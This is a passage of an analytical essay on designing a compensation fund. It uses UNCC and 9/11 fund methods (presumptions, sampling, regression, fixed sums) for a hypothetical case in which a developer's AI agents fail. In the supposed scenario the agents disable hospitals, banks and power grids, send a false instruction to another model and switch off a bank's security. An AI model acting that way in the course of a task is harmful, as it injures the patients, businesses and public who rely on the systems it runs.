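Some losses would come from people's reactions to the failure. If a hospital disconnected the agents to protect its patients, the resulting losses should count, just as the UNCC counted losses from the Allied operations. Losses from a general ban on AI products months later should not count, for the same practical reason that the UNCC excluded losses from the embargo.

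The list must not be too generous, because undeserved awards would reduce what other victims receive. Iraq eventually paid every award in full, so it bore the cost of any overpayment. In the example case, however, the developer pays $50 billion whatever the commission decides. If an overly generous list added $20 billion of undeserved claims, every claimant's share would fall from 25 cents on the dollar to less than 23. The developer would also have little financial reason to rebut individual claims, so the commission would need its own staff to look for contrary evidence.

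If a patient's surgery was cancelled and the hospital and date are on the list, the commission presumes that the agents caused the cancellation and pays for costs such as wasted travel and lost wages. A cancellation message sent before the failure would rebut that presumption. The patient would need medical evidence to claim for a worse illness. The UN Compensation Commission paid for injury from missing medical care if the care was indispensable and the patient had deteriorated acutely, but not for the normal progress of an existing disease. That rule is too strict for a patient whose operation would have stopped the disease from progressing, so a better test is whether surgery on the planned date would probably have prevented the harm.

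A shop that could not take cards would show that it used a listed payment network and submit its sales records from before the failure. Suppose it normally sells $1,000 of goods a day but sold only $5,000 in total over ten listed days. It lost $5,000 in sales and saved $3,000 on stock it did not have to replace, so its loss is $2,000. The commission should deduct from this the profit on any purchases that customers only postponed.

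A firm that used no listed system cannot claim for a fall in its share price caused by investors' worries about the economy. Its claim fails, like those that blamed the chaotic economic situation after the invasion of Kuwait. World stock markets are worth well over $100 trillion, so a 1 per cent fall would be at least five times all the approved losses in the example case. If a listed power failure had stopped the firm's factory, the firm could claim the lost profit but not the fall in its share price, because the share price already reflects expected profits.

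Suppose the agents would have kept a bank closed from day one to day six, and criminals independently locked its computers from day four to day ten. The fund should pay in full for the first six days. On days four to six either cause alone was enough to close the bank, as with the ship that could not enter port. The fund should pay nothing for days seven to ten unless the criminals got in because the agents had disabled the bank's security. In that case the attack resembles the looting in Kuwait, and the fund should cover the later losses too. The commission should deduct anything the bank recovers from its insurers or the criminals.

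### Several models and the developer's logs

One company's model may fail because of what another company's model did. For example, the developer's agent might send a false instruction to a grid operator's AI model, which then shuts down a substation. The power would have stayed on if either system had been absent, so both caused the loss. If each system would have shut down the substation on its own, the rule for parallel causes applies.

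The list should name the substation, because a shopkeeper without electricity cannot be expected to work out which model was responsible. The developer can seek a contribution from the other company afterwards. But the bench should list a system only after finding that the developer's agents contributed to its failure. Otherwise the developer would have to pay for failures caused entirely by other companies' agents.

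The bench should obtain a complete copy of the developer's logs before it draws up the list, and independent engineers should compare them with the records of hospitals, banks and grid operators. The bench should also publish a draft of the list so that people can report missing systems. A developer that wants to use its logs to rebut a claim should have to hand over all the relevant records, so that it can't select only the helpful ones. If the developer deleted records after learning of the failures, the bench could apply the Zurich tribunal's presumption to them.

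### Harm with no clear time or place

A list of places and dates can cover harm that appears late, provided something connects the harm to the event. The category B panel accepted claims for mine explosions after 2 March 1991, because the occupation had left several million mines and other explosives in Kuwait. Faulty code that the agents left in a hospital's computers could similarly cause an accident two years later, and engineers might be able to trace the accident to the code. Illnesses were harder to link to smoke from Kuwait's burning oil wells, so the panel required medical documents that mentioned both the illness and its cause.

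Presumptions work badly when the harm is small, gradual and spread across a large population. Suppose a flawed model assesses ten million loan applications over two years and raises the refusal rate from 20 to 21 per cent. The flaw has caused about 100,000 wrongful refusals out of 2.1 million. If the commission presumed that the flaw had caused every refusal, it would pay 21 people for each person the flaw had harmed.

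Loan claims may be better decided by testing than by presumption. If the applications survive, engineers can run them through a corrected model to see which ones it would have approved, and the commission could then pay those applicants. Nobody can run a similar test for harms like a gradual loss of professional skills or of trust in public institutions, so a commission that pays individuals for their losses should leave those harms out.

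## Checking and valuing millions of claims by statistics

Presumptions reduced what claimants had to prove, but the UNCC still had to check who had left Kuwait or Iraq and decide what lost belongings were worth. It received about 950,000 claims in category A and about 430,000 in category C, not counting the Egyptian transfers. The category C panel concluded that reading every claim was unrealistic. Instead, the commission matched names by computer, examined random samples and set many awards by formula.

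### Matching claims to travel records

Governments filed category A claims on diskettes and kept the claimants' documents, so the UNCC needed its own evidence that people had left. Thirty governments and two international organizations supplied lists of travellers, including flight manifests, border records and refugee-camp rosters. Iraq provided its records of foreigners who had left the country. The panel assessed each list before relying on it. If a list gave departure dates for most people on it, the panel assumed the others had left in the same period.

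The UN Compensation Commission's 1994 report describes how the computer then processed the claims:

1. It set aside claims with faulty codes, claims by Iraqi nationals and possible duplicates.
2. It put names and passport numbers into a standard format, so that AB/12345 on a claim would match AB-12345 on a passenger list.
3. It compared each claim with the lists, using details such as passport number, name, nationality, year of birth and sex.
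4. If several claimants matched the same traveller, it chose between them according to how much weight the panel had given each detail.

A match was good evidence that someone had left, but a failure to match proved little, because the lists did not include everyone and poor data could prevent the computer from finding people who were on them. The panel had built the first instalment mainly from claims that matched, so its 99 per cent match rate does not show how well matching worked overall.

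The panel also compared the number of claims from the ten main countries with independent estimates of how many of their people had fled. It found fewer claims than departures in every case, but the comparison was weak protection against fraud. About 500,000 Egyptians had left and 290,000 had claimed, so 100,000 invented claims would have passed the test. Estimates for Sri Lanka ranged from 79,000 to 101,000 departures, and its 88,000 claims were below only the higher figure.

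### Sampling the claims that did not match

The commission used sampling to decide more than 500,000 category A claims. *United Nations Compensation Commission* (1996), a collection of the commission's decisions and reports, includes the panel's notes on the method. Statisticians drew a random sample of claims from each government or organization with more than 100, and staff reviewed every claim from those with fewer.

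The claim form had boxes for claimants to tick to show what evidence they had attached, such as a boarding pass or a passport stamp. Staff examined the documents in the sample and calculated how often each type proved that the claimant had left in the right period. The panel then applied the result to everyone from that country whose claim listed the same type of document. Its notes illustrate this with a sample of 320 claims:

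| Evidence | Conclusive in the sample | Decision for the whole group |
|---|---|---|
| Boarding pass | 100% | Pay |
| Visa or passport stamp | 97% | Pay |
| Other documents | 96% | Pay |
| Written statement | 95% | Pay |
| Official identity card | 88% | Check the paper file, unless the claimant also has evidence of another type in this table |

This let the panel concentrate on the claimants with the weakest evidence. But the percentages covered only people who had attached the document, while the awards went to everyone the database recorded as having attached it. The method could therefore fail to detect people who had ticked a box and attached nothing.

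The panel cited American mass litigation as a precedent, including *Cimino v. Raymark*, a Texas asbestos case. The judge held trials for 160 plaintiffs and used the results to set damages for more than 2,000. An appeals court rejected the method in 1998, partly because it denied the defendant a jury's decision on each plaintiff's damages. An international commission has no juries, but sampling still makes one person's award depend on other people's evidence.

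For small claims, the speed probably justified that sacrifice. The United Nations Compensation Commission's *Category "A" Claims (Claims for Departure from Iraq or Kuwait)* dates the panel's first report to October 1994 and its sixth to October 1996. The commission expected the sixth instalment to complete nearly all of the 950,000 claims.

### Grouping category C claims

Category C claims were more complicated because the form covered more than 20 types of loss. Claimants reported an average of about three each, for a total of up to 1.3 million separate losses. Excluding those from Egypt and Kuwait, which filed electronically, the claims and their attachments ran to about 7 million pages. Some claimants entered the same loss twice or used the wrong pages, and others attached evidence that belonged to someone else's claim.

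After a first instalment of 2,873 claims, the panel grouped claims by type of loss and selected for the second instalment claims that a computer could process without special problems. Claims for losses such as death and serious injury needed individual attention and had to wait. According to the UN Compensation Commission's 1996 report, the panel approved 62,121 of the 62,337 claims in the second instalment, for a total of $425 million, or about $6,800 each. The approval rate was over 99 per cent partly because the panel had selected straightforward claims.

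The panel used sampling for claims of mental pain and anguish from two groups, Kuwaitis who had hidden from Iraqi forces and nationals of OECD countries (mostly rich economies) whom Iraq had targeted as hostages. In the samples, 99.5 per cent of the Kuwaiti claims for hiding met the criteria, as did all the OECD nationals' claims for hiding and about 94 per cent of their claims for being held for more than three days.

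The panel approved compensation for both groups and based each award on the number of days stated on the form. If the sample was accurate, about 6 per cent of the OECD nationals who claimed for detention received money without meeting the criteria. The panel could have offset the overpayment by cutting every award by 6 per cent, but the genuine hostages would have borne nearly all of the cut.

### Valuing belongings by regression

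About 250,000 people claimed for clothes, furniture and other personal property. Around 90 per cent of them sent some evidence besides the claim form, but the panel found the documents too varied to produce consistent values. It decided to compare each claim with claims from people in similar circumstances.

It did this by regression, a statistical method that finds the formula that best predicts one number from several others. The number here was the amount claimed. In simplified form, the formula was:

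log(amount claimed) = constant + a × log(monthly income) + b × married + c × months employed + … + country effect + residual

"Married" is 1 for a married claimant and 0 for anyone else. The country effect is a separate figure for each government that filed claims, or for a group of similar governments if they had filed few claims. The residual is the part of the claim that the formula cannot explain. A computer calculated the values of a, b, c and the other weights that made the sum of the squared residuals as small as possible. Using logarithms reduced the influence of a few very large claims.

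The full formulas also used age, sex, country of residence and whether the claimant had lost two or more vehicles. Those for belongings included the size of any lost bank account, and those for departure costs included the departure date. Professors Yves Balasko and Gilbert Ritschard of the University of Geneva advised on the work. Before fitting the formulas, staff removed claims that differed sharply from others filed by the same government. That left 56,092 claims for belongings and 7,343 for departure costs.

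| Type of loss | Variation explained | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Food during departure | 37% | $506 |
| Transport | 45% | $773 |
| Lodging, relocation and other departure costs | 48% | $1,637 |
| Other personal property | 64% | $4,395 |
| Clothes | 69% | $1,141 |
| Household furnishings and personal effects | 78% | $3,681 |

"Variation explained" is the share of the differences between claims (measured in logarithms) that the formula accounts for. The standard error is roughly the typical gap between a claim and the formula's prediction. The commission's technical note calls 50 per cent relatively high for this kind of data, and all three formulas for departure costs explained less than that. Even the formula that explained the most variation had a standard error of nearly $3,700, which is large compared with an average award of $6,800 for a whole claim.

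The panel awarded either the amount claimed or the formula's figure, whichever was lower. This rule limited exaggeration, but it also left some honest claimants with less than they had lost. Suppose two people with the same income, family and job history lost belongings worth $3,000 and $5,000, and the formula gives about $3,900 for both. The first would receive the full $3,000, but the second would receive about $1,100 less than they lost, and only Iraq would gain from the reduction.

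### When many claimants exaggerate

The formulas predicted what people claimed, which may have differed from what they lost. If most claimants exaggerated, they would raise the amounts against which the panel judged their claims.

Suppose equal numbers of people from two countries each lost $4,000 of belongings. Claimants from the first country ask for $4,000, but those from the second have all heard that the commission will cut their claims, so they ask for $6,000. Because the formula includes a separate effect for each country, it predicts $4,000 for the first group and $6,000 for the second. Everyone receives the full amount claimed, so the second group gets 50 per cent more than it lost.

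Leaving out the country effect would reduce the problem but not solve it. The formula would then predict about $4,900 for everyone, so the second group would still get $900 too much each. The formula would also underpay people from countries whose workers really had owned more. The commission found that the submitting government was a highly significant variable, but its effect could have reflected real differences in wealth as well as different habits of claiming.

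Most of the commission's tests could not have detected exaggeration by a whole group. The commission got similar results when it tried the formulas on claims it had not used to build them, but those claims would have contained the same exaggeration. The most useful test compared the results for belongings with outside data on the wealth and possessions of people living in Iraq and Kuwait. The commission says the comparison "generally confirmed" the results, which is some reassurance, but it gives no figures. It describes no equivalent test for departure costs, although the professors said the findings were generally consistent with outside data where such data existed.

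A better method would have been to value a random sample of claims individually and build the formula from those values. The commission considered and rejected this because the documents were poor and the losses varied so much that the sample would have been too large to manage. A commission for the example case would have better evidence, since banks, employers and shops keep electronic records. Assessors could check a few hundred claims in each country. If claims averaging $3,000 turned out to be worth $2,400, the commission could multiply the formula's figures for that country by 0.8, and a typical claimant who had honestly asked for $2,400 would lose nothing.

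### Formulas for pay and vehicles

For lost earnings, the panel multiplied each claimant's reported monthly pay by seven to cover unpaid wages, bonuses, severance pay and other losses from the job. The panel based the multiplier on labour law in Iraq and Kuwait, a study of end-of-employment payments and the evidence in the claims. It also took into account that many people would have found other work.

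People who had earned $750 a month or less received seven months' pay regardless of how much they had claimed. Anyone who had earned more received the lower of seven months' pay and the amount claimed.

| Monthly pay | Amount claimed | Seven months' pay | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | $1,500 | $2,100 | $2,100 |
| $300 | $5,000 | $2,100 | $2,100 |
| $1,500 | $8,000 | $10,500 | $8,000 |
| $1,500 | $15,000 | $10,500 | $10,500 |

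Low earners could therefore receive more than they had asked for. The panel allowed this because many had struggled to describe their losses on the form. But the rule created an abrupt cut-off. A worker who had earned $750 a month and claimed $3,000 would receive $5,250, while one who had earned $751 and claimed the same would receive $3,000. A gradual transition between the two rules would have been fairer and only slightly harder to program.

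The panel tested the formula on 60,374 claims, about 60 per cent of them from people who had earned less than $750 a month. Before the limit for higher earners, awarding each claimant seven months' pay came to about 47 per cent less than the total claimed. The formula prevented people from inflating the number of months they had lost, but it relied on the monthly pay they reported, so a low earner who overstated their pay by $100 a month would gain $700. Over 92 per cent of claimants had sent some supporting evidence, such as a contract or work permit, though people with lower incomes generally had weaker evidence.

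For vehicles, the panel awarded the lowest of the amount claimed, the original cost and a standard market price, which it took from a table organized by make, model and year for 1980 to 1990.

If someone claimed $9,000 for a car that had cost $12,000 and the table gave $7,500, the award was $7,500. If another owner had bought the same model second-hand for $5,000, that owner could receive at most $5,000, even if replacing the car would have cost $7,500. This was harsh on people who had found a bargain. But the table's prices did not depend on the claims, so even if every owner had exaggerated, nobody could have received more than the market value.

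### Duplicate claims

Some duplicates arose without fraud, because governments had submitted the same claims more than once or the secretariat had accidentally loaded them into its computers twice. In 1994 the category A panel warned that its software would probably miss some duplicates, because it could only compare the details on the forms. For example, putting names in capital letters did not help if a name was spelled Mohammed on one form and Muhammad on another.

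The commission did not fully confront the problem until 2003, after most individual claimants had received their money. Gaffey reports that an investigation found $82.9 million in duplicate and excessive awards, involving 30,000 claims, or about 2 per cent of successful individual claims. The commission had not yet paid some of this money, which left $74.9 million to recover.

It told the 70 affected governments and other submitting entities to get the money back from claimants, but most had little success because so much time had passed. The Governing Council then deducted money from awards it still owed to some of the governments themselves. In the end it wrote off $30.1 million, or about 0.26 per cent of the amount awarded to individuals.

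Gaffey considers this a very low error rate for mass claims processing with the technology of the time. It is low partly because it leaves out the money the commission recovered. Before recoveries, the errors came to about 0.7 per cent of individual awards. Neither figure includes undiscovered false claims or exaggerated losses, so the true error rate must have been higher.

If 2 per cent of the small claims in the example case were duplicates, the commission would wrongly pay 200,000 claims, or $150 million at $750 each. It should finish searching for duplicates before it pays anyone. It could compare bank accounts, phone numbers and identity documents as well as names, though some relatives share an account. The commission could also hold back part of each government's own award until it had checked the claims the government had filed for others.

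### How much checking is worth its cost

A random sample would tell the commission roughly how many of the 10 million small claims were invalid. A standard formula gives the number of claims to examine:

n = z² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Here n is the sample size, p is the expected share of invalid claims and d is the margin of error. For 95 per cent confidence, z is 1.96. If the commission drew many samples at this confidence level, about 95 per cent of them would give a result within the margin of error of the true rate. If the commission cannot estimate p, it should use 0.5, which gives the largest sample. For a margin of one percentage point, the sample size is 1.96² × 0.25 ÷ 0.01², or 9,604 claims.

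When the total number of claims is large, it hardly affects the sample size needed, as the category A panel's statisticians also noted. An average country with 167,000 small claims would still need a sample of about 9,080 for the same precision. Samples of that size in all 60 countries would cover about 545,000 claims. If the commission accepted a margin of error of three percentage points for each country, it would need to sample only about 64,000 claims in total.

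Suppose the sample shows that 6 per cent of claims are invalid. Approving all 10 million would then include 600,000 invalid claims, worth $1.8 billion at $3,000 each. If the fund could pay awards in full and reviewers caught every invalid claim, reviewing all claims individually would save money only if it cost less than $180 a claim. If reviewers caught two-thirds of the invalid claims, the limit would be $120.

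In the example case the limit is much lower, because the fund can pay only 25 cents on the dollar. Invalid claimants would receive $450 million, so honest claimants would gain from a complete review only if it cost less than $45 a claim. Checking every claim carefully could easily cost more than that.

Matching claims against existing records could show which ones are worth reviewing carefully. Suppose bank, hospital and power-company records confirm 8 million of the claims, but 100,000 of those are still invalid. The other 500,000 invalid claims are among the 2 million that did not match. Reviewing an unmatched claim would then be worthwhile if it cost up to about $188, but reviewing a matched one only if it cost less than about $9.

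A sample cannot find every fraudster, however. If a criminal group filed 10,000 false claims, a random sample of 9,604 would contain only about ten of them. A small sample would also not deter people who expected to get away with fraud. With a 1 per cent chance of an audit, a false claim for $750 is profitable on average unless the penalty is more than about $74,000. The commission should also search for signs of organized fraud, such as hundreds of claims from one device or many hospital letters with identical wording.

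### False documents and automated review

AI forgeries would make the UNCC's document checks less reliable today. Reviewers could detect the fraud when the seven people in the Palestinian programme submitted copies of one passport, but a forger could now quickly make seven different passports. If many claimants submitted such forgeries, reviewers might find nearly every document in a sample conclusive, and the commission would then approve everyone who had submitted that type of document.

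Records that claimants cannot alter would be much stronger evidence. For example, the commission should ask the hospital whether it cancelled an operation instead of relying on a letter the patient uploaded. People without such records, like street traders who deal in cash, should still be able to claim. The commission could interview a random sample of them by phone or in person and ask about details that a genuine customer or neighbour could confirm.

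AI could also help review claims, but even a small error rate would affect many honest people. Suppose a program flags 90 per cent of invalid claims and wrongly flags 2 per cent of valid ones. If 6 per cent of the 10 million claims are invalid, the program flags 540,000 invalid claims and 188,000 valid ones, so about a quarter of the flagged claims are valid. If only 1 per cent of claims are invalid, more than two-thirds of the flagged claims are valid.

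Someone should therefore review each flagged claim before the commission refuses it. At $100 a review, checking all 728,000 flagged claims in the first case would cost about $73 million. If the reviewers decided correctly, they would stop $405 million from going to invalid claimants.

Michigan's unemployment agency lacked such reviews between 2013 and 2015, when it let a computer system called MiDAS accuse people of fraud, often without any human involvement. The state later reviewed about 22,000 of its automatic fraud findings and concluded that 93 per cent were wrong. MiDAS was much simpler than current AI, but a better program could cause similar harm if nobody measured its errors. The commission could measure them by having people assess a random sample of claims without seeing the program's decisions. The sample should include claims the program had approved, because reviewing only the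 flagged ones would not reveal the fraud it had missed.

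## Fixed sums or individual valuation

The UNCC used formulas to estimate lost pay and belongings. For departures, serious injuries and deaths, it paid standard sums set by its Governing Council. The original VCF (2001 to 2004) calculated a separate award for every family. It cost far more per claim, and the man who ran it later concluded that equal payments might have been better.

### The UNCC's standard sums

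| Claim | One person | Family |
|---|---|---|
| Departure (category A) | $2,500 | $5,000 |
| Departure, for claimants who gave up all other individual claims | $4,000 | $8,000 |
| Serious injury or death (category B) | $2,500 | Up to $10,000 |

These sums did not depend on income, so $2,500 was more than eight months' pay for a labourer who had earned $300 a month, but less than one month's pay for an engineer who had earned $3,000 a month.

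The higher departure payment let people with few possessions avoid a second claim. A single person gained $1,500 by taking it, but the average category C award was $7,700. Anyone who had lost a furnished flat or several months' wages therefore did better to keep the right to claim more. A bereaved family that took the higher payment of $8,000 could lose money, because it also gave up its claim for the death. The UN Compensation Commission planned computer checks to catch people who took the higher sum and claimed again in another category.

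Gaffey explains that in category B, by contrast, the payment counted as interim relief if a family's actual loss exceeded $2,500, and the family could claim the rest in another category. A widow could therefore receive $2,500 fairly quickly and claim her husband's lost income in category C or D.

### How the VCF began

The VCF was part of a rescue of the American airlines. Congress feared that the industry would collapse after the attacks of 11 September 2001 (Feinberg, Biros and colleagues, *Final Report of the Special Master*, 2004). The act that created the VCF, reprinted in the report's second volume, gave airlines $5 billion in compensation and up to $10 billion in loan guarantees. It also limited their liability for the attacks to their insurance cover.

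Bereaved families could sue for a share of that insurance or apply to the fund. Applicants could still sue people who had knowingly taken part in the plot, and could sue for benefits such as unpaid life insurance. The Congressional Research Service's *The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund (VCF)* notes that Congress set no limit on any one award or on the total. Because taxpayers financed the awards, a large one to one family took nothing from another. (The reopened VCF had a fixed budget and had to cut awards in 2019.)

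The Attorney General appointed Kenneth Feinberg, a lawyer who worked without pay, as special master. Feinberg helped write the rules and made the final decision on every award, and claimants could not appeal to a court.

### The formula

For each death, the fund calculated:

award = lost earnings and benefits + $250,000 + $100,000 × (number of spouses and dependants) − insurance, pensions and similar payments

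The fixed sums covered suffering and the loss of a family member. The $250,000 roughly matched what federal programmes paid when a soldier or police officer died on duty. It was the same for nearly everyone because Feinberg and the Justice Department saw no fair way to decide that one victim had suffered more than another.

The fund usually based its estimate of lost earnings on the victim's average income in 1998–2001. The standard formula excluded income above $231,000, a level that only 2 per cent of Americans exceeded, but families could ask for more at a hearing. For children and students, the fund generally used the average American wage. For homemakers and retired people, it estimated the cost of replacing their work at home.

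The table shows two invented cases, a restaurant worker who earned $24,000 a year and a bond trader who earned $400,000. Each was 35 and left a spouse and two children. The tax rates, personal spending and 28 remaining working years are illustrative, and the example assumes that future pay rises cancel out the discount for receiving the money early.

| Step | Restaurant worker | Bond trader |
|---|---|---|
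| Income the formula counts | $24,000 | $231,000 |
| Subtract tax (10% and 30%) | $21,600 | $161,700 |
| Add pension contributions of 4% of income and $2,400 for health insurance | $24,960 | $173,340 |
| Subtract 3% for the risk of unemployment | $24,200 | $168,100 |
| Subtract the victim's own spending (20% and 10%) | $19,400 | $151,300 |
| Multiply by 28 years | $542,000 | $4,237,000 |
| Add the fixed sums | $1,092,000 | $4,787,000 |
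| Subtract insurance and similar payments (15% and 29%) | $930,000 | $3,400,000 |

The deductions in the last row are the actual averages for victims at these income levels. The trader earned almost 17 times as much as the restaurant worker, but the trader's family receives less than four times as much as the worker's family. The real awards also rose much more slowly than income. Families of victims who had earned less than $25,000 received about $1.1 million on average, and families of those who had earned $4 million or more received $6.4 million.

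### What the fund paid

The VCF paid $7.05 billion. Of this, $6.0 billion went to the families of 2,880 people who died and the rest to 2,680 people with injuries. Death awards ranged from $250,000 to $7.1 million, with an average of $2.08 million and a median of $1.68 million. The average death award was about 600 times the average category B award at the UNCC, although families there could claim more in other categories.

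About 97 per cent of the bereaved families took part in the fund. RAND, an American research organization, found in *Compensation for Losses from the 9/11 Attacks* (2004) that roughly 70 families were suing over deaths instead. Feinberg attributes much of the high participation to the fund's openness. His staff helped families find documents and held hearings on more than two-thirds of the death claims. But Congress had also made suing unattractive by limiting the airlines' liability, so the high participation doesn't prove that families thought the awards were fair.

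The awards also may not have covered what families had lost. RAND could not tell whether they made up for lost earnings, because the fund had not published data on how Feinberg treated high earners. But it found that the payments for suffering were well below what juries had awarded after plane crashes in the 1990s.

The fund cost $86.9 million to run, or 1.2 per cent of the awards. That is about $11,700 for each of the 7,403 claims it received, compared with $158 at the UNCC. At the VCF's rate, reviewing 20,000 deaths in the example case would cost about $235 million, which is expensive but possible. Reviewing all 10 million small claims would cost $117 billion, more than twice what the developer can pay.

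### Feinberg's case for equal payments

Different awards for each family caused resentment. Feinberg recalls firefighters' widows asking, "Why am I receiving less money than the stockbroker's widow?" Families who had bought life insurance objected that neighbours who had spent the money on holidays and cars received larger awards.

Firefighters' families received an average of $1.64 million from the VCF, compared with $2.46 million for those of workers in finance and related professions, partly because the fund deducted the generous pensions the firefighters' families would receive. RAND's figures, which add insurance and charity and include people with serious injuries, imply an average of about $4.2 million for emergency workers and $3.1 million for civilians. A firefighter's widow could be better off in total and still feel that the government had valued her husband's life less.

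In the final report, Feinberg suggested that a future fund might pay every family the same amount. The staff would only have to decide who was eligible, without guessing what a victim might have earned in 2025, and families would have less reason to compare awards. He accepted that critics could call this "rough justice".

Sebok (2004) replied in *The Post-September 11 Compensation of Different Victim Groups* that equal payments would probably have made the fund much less successful. The awards by income level suggest that the highest earners' families would have had more reason to sue. If the VCF had divided the same $6.0 billion equally, each family would have received $2.08 million, just over half the average of $4.05 million that went to the 476 families of victims who had earned at least $200,000. If all 476 had sued instead, participation would have dropped from 97 per cent to about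 81 per cent, and Congress would have been less successful in keeping the airlines out of court.

Several high earners' families sued Feinberg in January 2003, claiming among other things that the rules imposed an unlawful cap on awards. The appeals court agreed that a cap would be unlawful but found that he had not imposed one. RAND doubted that equal payments would have reduced the resentment, since the highest earners' families were unhappy even with awards based partly on income.

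Feinberg partly anticipated the problem of lawsuits by proposing that if the equal sum was modest, perhaps $250,000, families should also be free to sue. A fund that required them to give up that right would have to pay enough to make the exchange fair. Sebok's objection is therefore much stronger against an equal payment that replaces lawsuits than against one that leaves families free to sue.

Letting families do both is easier when the fund and the defendant have separate money. After September 11, the Treasury financed the fund, and the airlines' insurers would have paid any damages. In the example case, the fund and any damages would both come from the developer's $50 billion.

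### Three ways to value 20,000 deaths

Only 30 of the people whose deaths the VCF compensated lived outside the United States, so the fund hardly had to consider how to value a death in a much poorer country. A commission in the example case would have to do so thousands of times.

Suppose 5,000 of the victims lived in high-income countries, 10,000 in middle-income countries and 5,000 in low-income countries. Half of each group worked and earned 1.5 times their country's average income per person. The others were children, retired people or patients too ill to work, who would probably make up much of the death toll when hospitals failed.

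The commission could use one of these methods:

- **One worldwide sum:** every family is awarded $500,000.
- **National income:** every family is awarded 25 times the country's average income per person.
- **Individual earnings:** every family is awarded $200,000 plus 20 times what the victim earned in a year.

| | High-income countries | Middle-income countries | Low-income countries |
|---|---|---|---|
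| Average income per person | $60,000 | $9,000 | $2,000 |
| One worldwide sum | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| National income | $1.5 million | $225,000 | $50,000 |
| Individual earnings, victim worked | $2.0 million | $470,000 | $260,000 |
| Individual earnings, victim did not work | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |

With these figures, each method produces the example's $10 billion of approved losses for deaths but divides it differently. Families in low-income countries receive 25 per cent of the money under the worldwide sum, 11.5 per cent under individual earnings and 2.5 per cent under national income. Families in high-income countries receive 25, 55 and 75 per cent respectively. A retired patient's family in a high-income country receives the most under national income and the least under individual earnings.

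The level of the awards matters as much as the method. If the commission awarded every family the VCF's average of $2.08 million, deaths would account for $42 billion of approved losses instead of $10 billion, and the fund could pay all claimants less than 22 cents on the dollar instead of 25.

### Equality, need, tort law and deterrence

The equality argument for one worldwide sum is that nobody's life is worth more than anyone else's. Awards based on earnings also reproduce unfairness in the labour market. The VCF calculated women's awards using men's longer working lives and faster pay growth, but women's families received $1.44 million on average, against $2.28 million for men's. The usual reply is that compensation for lost earnings reflects the family's loss, not the value of the victim's life. That is a good reason to compensate for lost earnings separately, but it doesn't justify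 paying less for grief in a poor country.

Need is harder to apply because it can support either method. At 25 cents on the dollar, the worldwide sum would pay each family $125,000, which is about two years of average income in the high-income countries and more than 60 years in the low-income ones. Payments scaled to national income would replace just over six years of average income everywhere. Scaling would therefore help families keep their homes and previous way of life more evenly, but the worldwide sum is much better for helping the poorest people most. It would also give people in low-income countries a strong incentive to invent deaths, so the commission would have to check death records carefully.

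Tort law, which compensates people for wrongful harm, supports basing awards on individual earnings. So does the principle that RAND calls corrective justice, under which benefits should equal the actual loss. A family that relied on $90,000 a year has lost more money than one that relied on $3,000. The argument is weaker when the fund is short of money, because a fund that pays 25 cents on the dollar cannot return anyone to their financial position before the loss.

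High earners' families might still insist on full damages. Suppose the commission chose the worldwide sum, and all 5,000 families in high-income countries sued the developer and collected $1.5 million each. They would take $7.5 billion, and everyone else would receive about 21.5 cents on the dollar instead of 25. To prevent this, the developer's home state would have to bar such lawsuits, or the commission would have to offer these families more than $125,000.

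Deterrence depends on how much each death costs the developer. If a death costs $1.5 million in a rich country and $50,000 in a poor one, a company can save money by testing risky agents in the poor one. A single worldwide sum removes that incentive. It could also discourage companies from offering useful products, such as medical software, in countries where customers can pay very little. Neither effect would matter much in the example case, since the developer pays $50 billion whatever the commission awards. Both would matter more in smaller accidents, where the developer could pay every award in full.

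### A fixed sum first, then optional review

The commission can combine fixed sums with individual valuation. Category B offered a quick standard payment and the chance to claim more, and the VCF advanced $50,000 each to 216 bereaved families who needed money before it had calculated their awards.

In the example case, deaths account for $10 billion of approved losses, so the families' share of the developer's money is $2.5 billion. The commission could pay every family $75,000 as soon as it had confirmed the death and the family relationship. That would cost $1.5 billion, which the developer's first $20 billion could easily cover. The remaining $1 billion would go to families who asked for an individual review of lost earnings.

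If all 10,000 families of working victims applied, their lost earnings would come to $6 billion at 20 times annual pay, and the $1 billion would cover about 17 cents on the dollar. The average payments would be:

| Victim | Fixed sum | Payment for lost earnings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker in a high-income country | $75,000 | $300,000 | $375,000 |
| Worker in a middle-income country | $75,000 | $45,000 | $120,000 |
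| Worker in a low-income country | $75,000 | $10,000 | $85,000 |
| Anyone who did not work | $75,000 | $0 | $75,000 |

This approach gives every family the same amount for the death itself and gives more to families that depended on a large income. High earners' families would still receive far less than a court might award, so the commission would need the home state to bar separate lawsuits. The commission would also need to cap the earnings it counted. Without a cap, the family of an executive who earned $5 million a year could receive nearly $17 million, as much as the fixed sums for more than 200 families.

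A review must never reduce the fixed sum, or cautious families will be afraid to request a review. The commission could deduct life insurance from the payment for lost earnings, as the VCF did, but should not deduct it from the fixed sum. Families who had saved for a disaster would then lose only part of the benefit of having saved.

At the VCF's cost of $11,700 a claim, the commission would spend more on a full review than the average worker's family in a low-income country would gain from it. The commission could use a simple salary formula for these families instead, or copy the UNCC and offer them an extra $10,000 to give up the review. A family that has just lost its main income may accept any offer of quick cash, so it should have a year to change its mind, with the $10,000 deducted from any later award.

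## Compensating environmental and public-health damage

Awards for deaths, lost pay and belongings went to identifiable people. Iraq's invasion of Kuwait also damaged deserts, coastlines and the health of whole populations. No individual could prove what share of that damage was theirs, so governments claimed compensation for it.

The 700 or so oil wells that retreating Iraqi forces set on fire burned an estimated 6 million barrels a day for nearly ten months. Iraqi forces also piped oil into the Persian Gulf, and Kuwait put the amount in its own waters at about 11 million barrels. Trenches, mines, military vehicles and refugees' livestock damaged the desert. The Governing Council listed five kinds of cost or loss that governments could claim for:

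- preventing or limiting damage, including fighting the fires
- reasonable measures to clean and restore the environment
- monitoring and assessing the damage
- monitoring public health and screening people for illness
- damage to natural resources, or their depletion

The UNCC called these F4 claims. According to Gaffey, 12 governments filed 168 of them for about $85 billion, and the commission made 109 awards worth $5.3 billion. Of this, $4.3 billion was for restoration that Iran, Jordan, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia had yet to carry out. Six governments from outside the region claimed mainly for helping Kuwait put out the fires.

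Governments received about 6 per cent of what they claimed, but this average is misleading because the rate was far lower for the final group of claims. Those claims were largely for health damage and the temporary loss of natural resources. The same four countries claimed $47.8 billion in that group and received $252 million, or about 0.5 per cent. On all other F4 claims, governments received roughly 14 per cent, close to the UNCC's overall figure of 15 per cent.

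### Studies first, claims later

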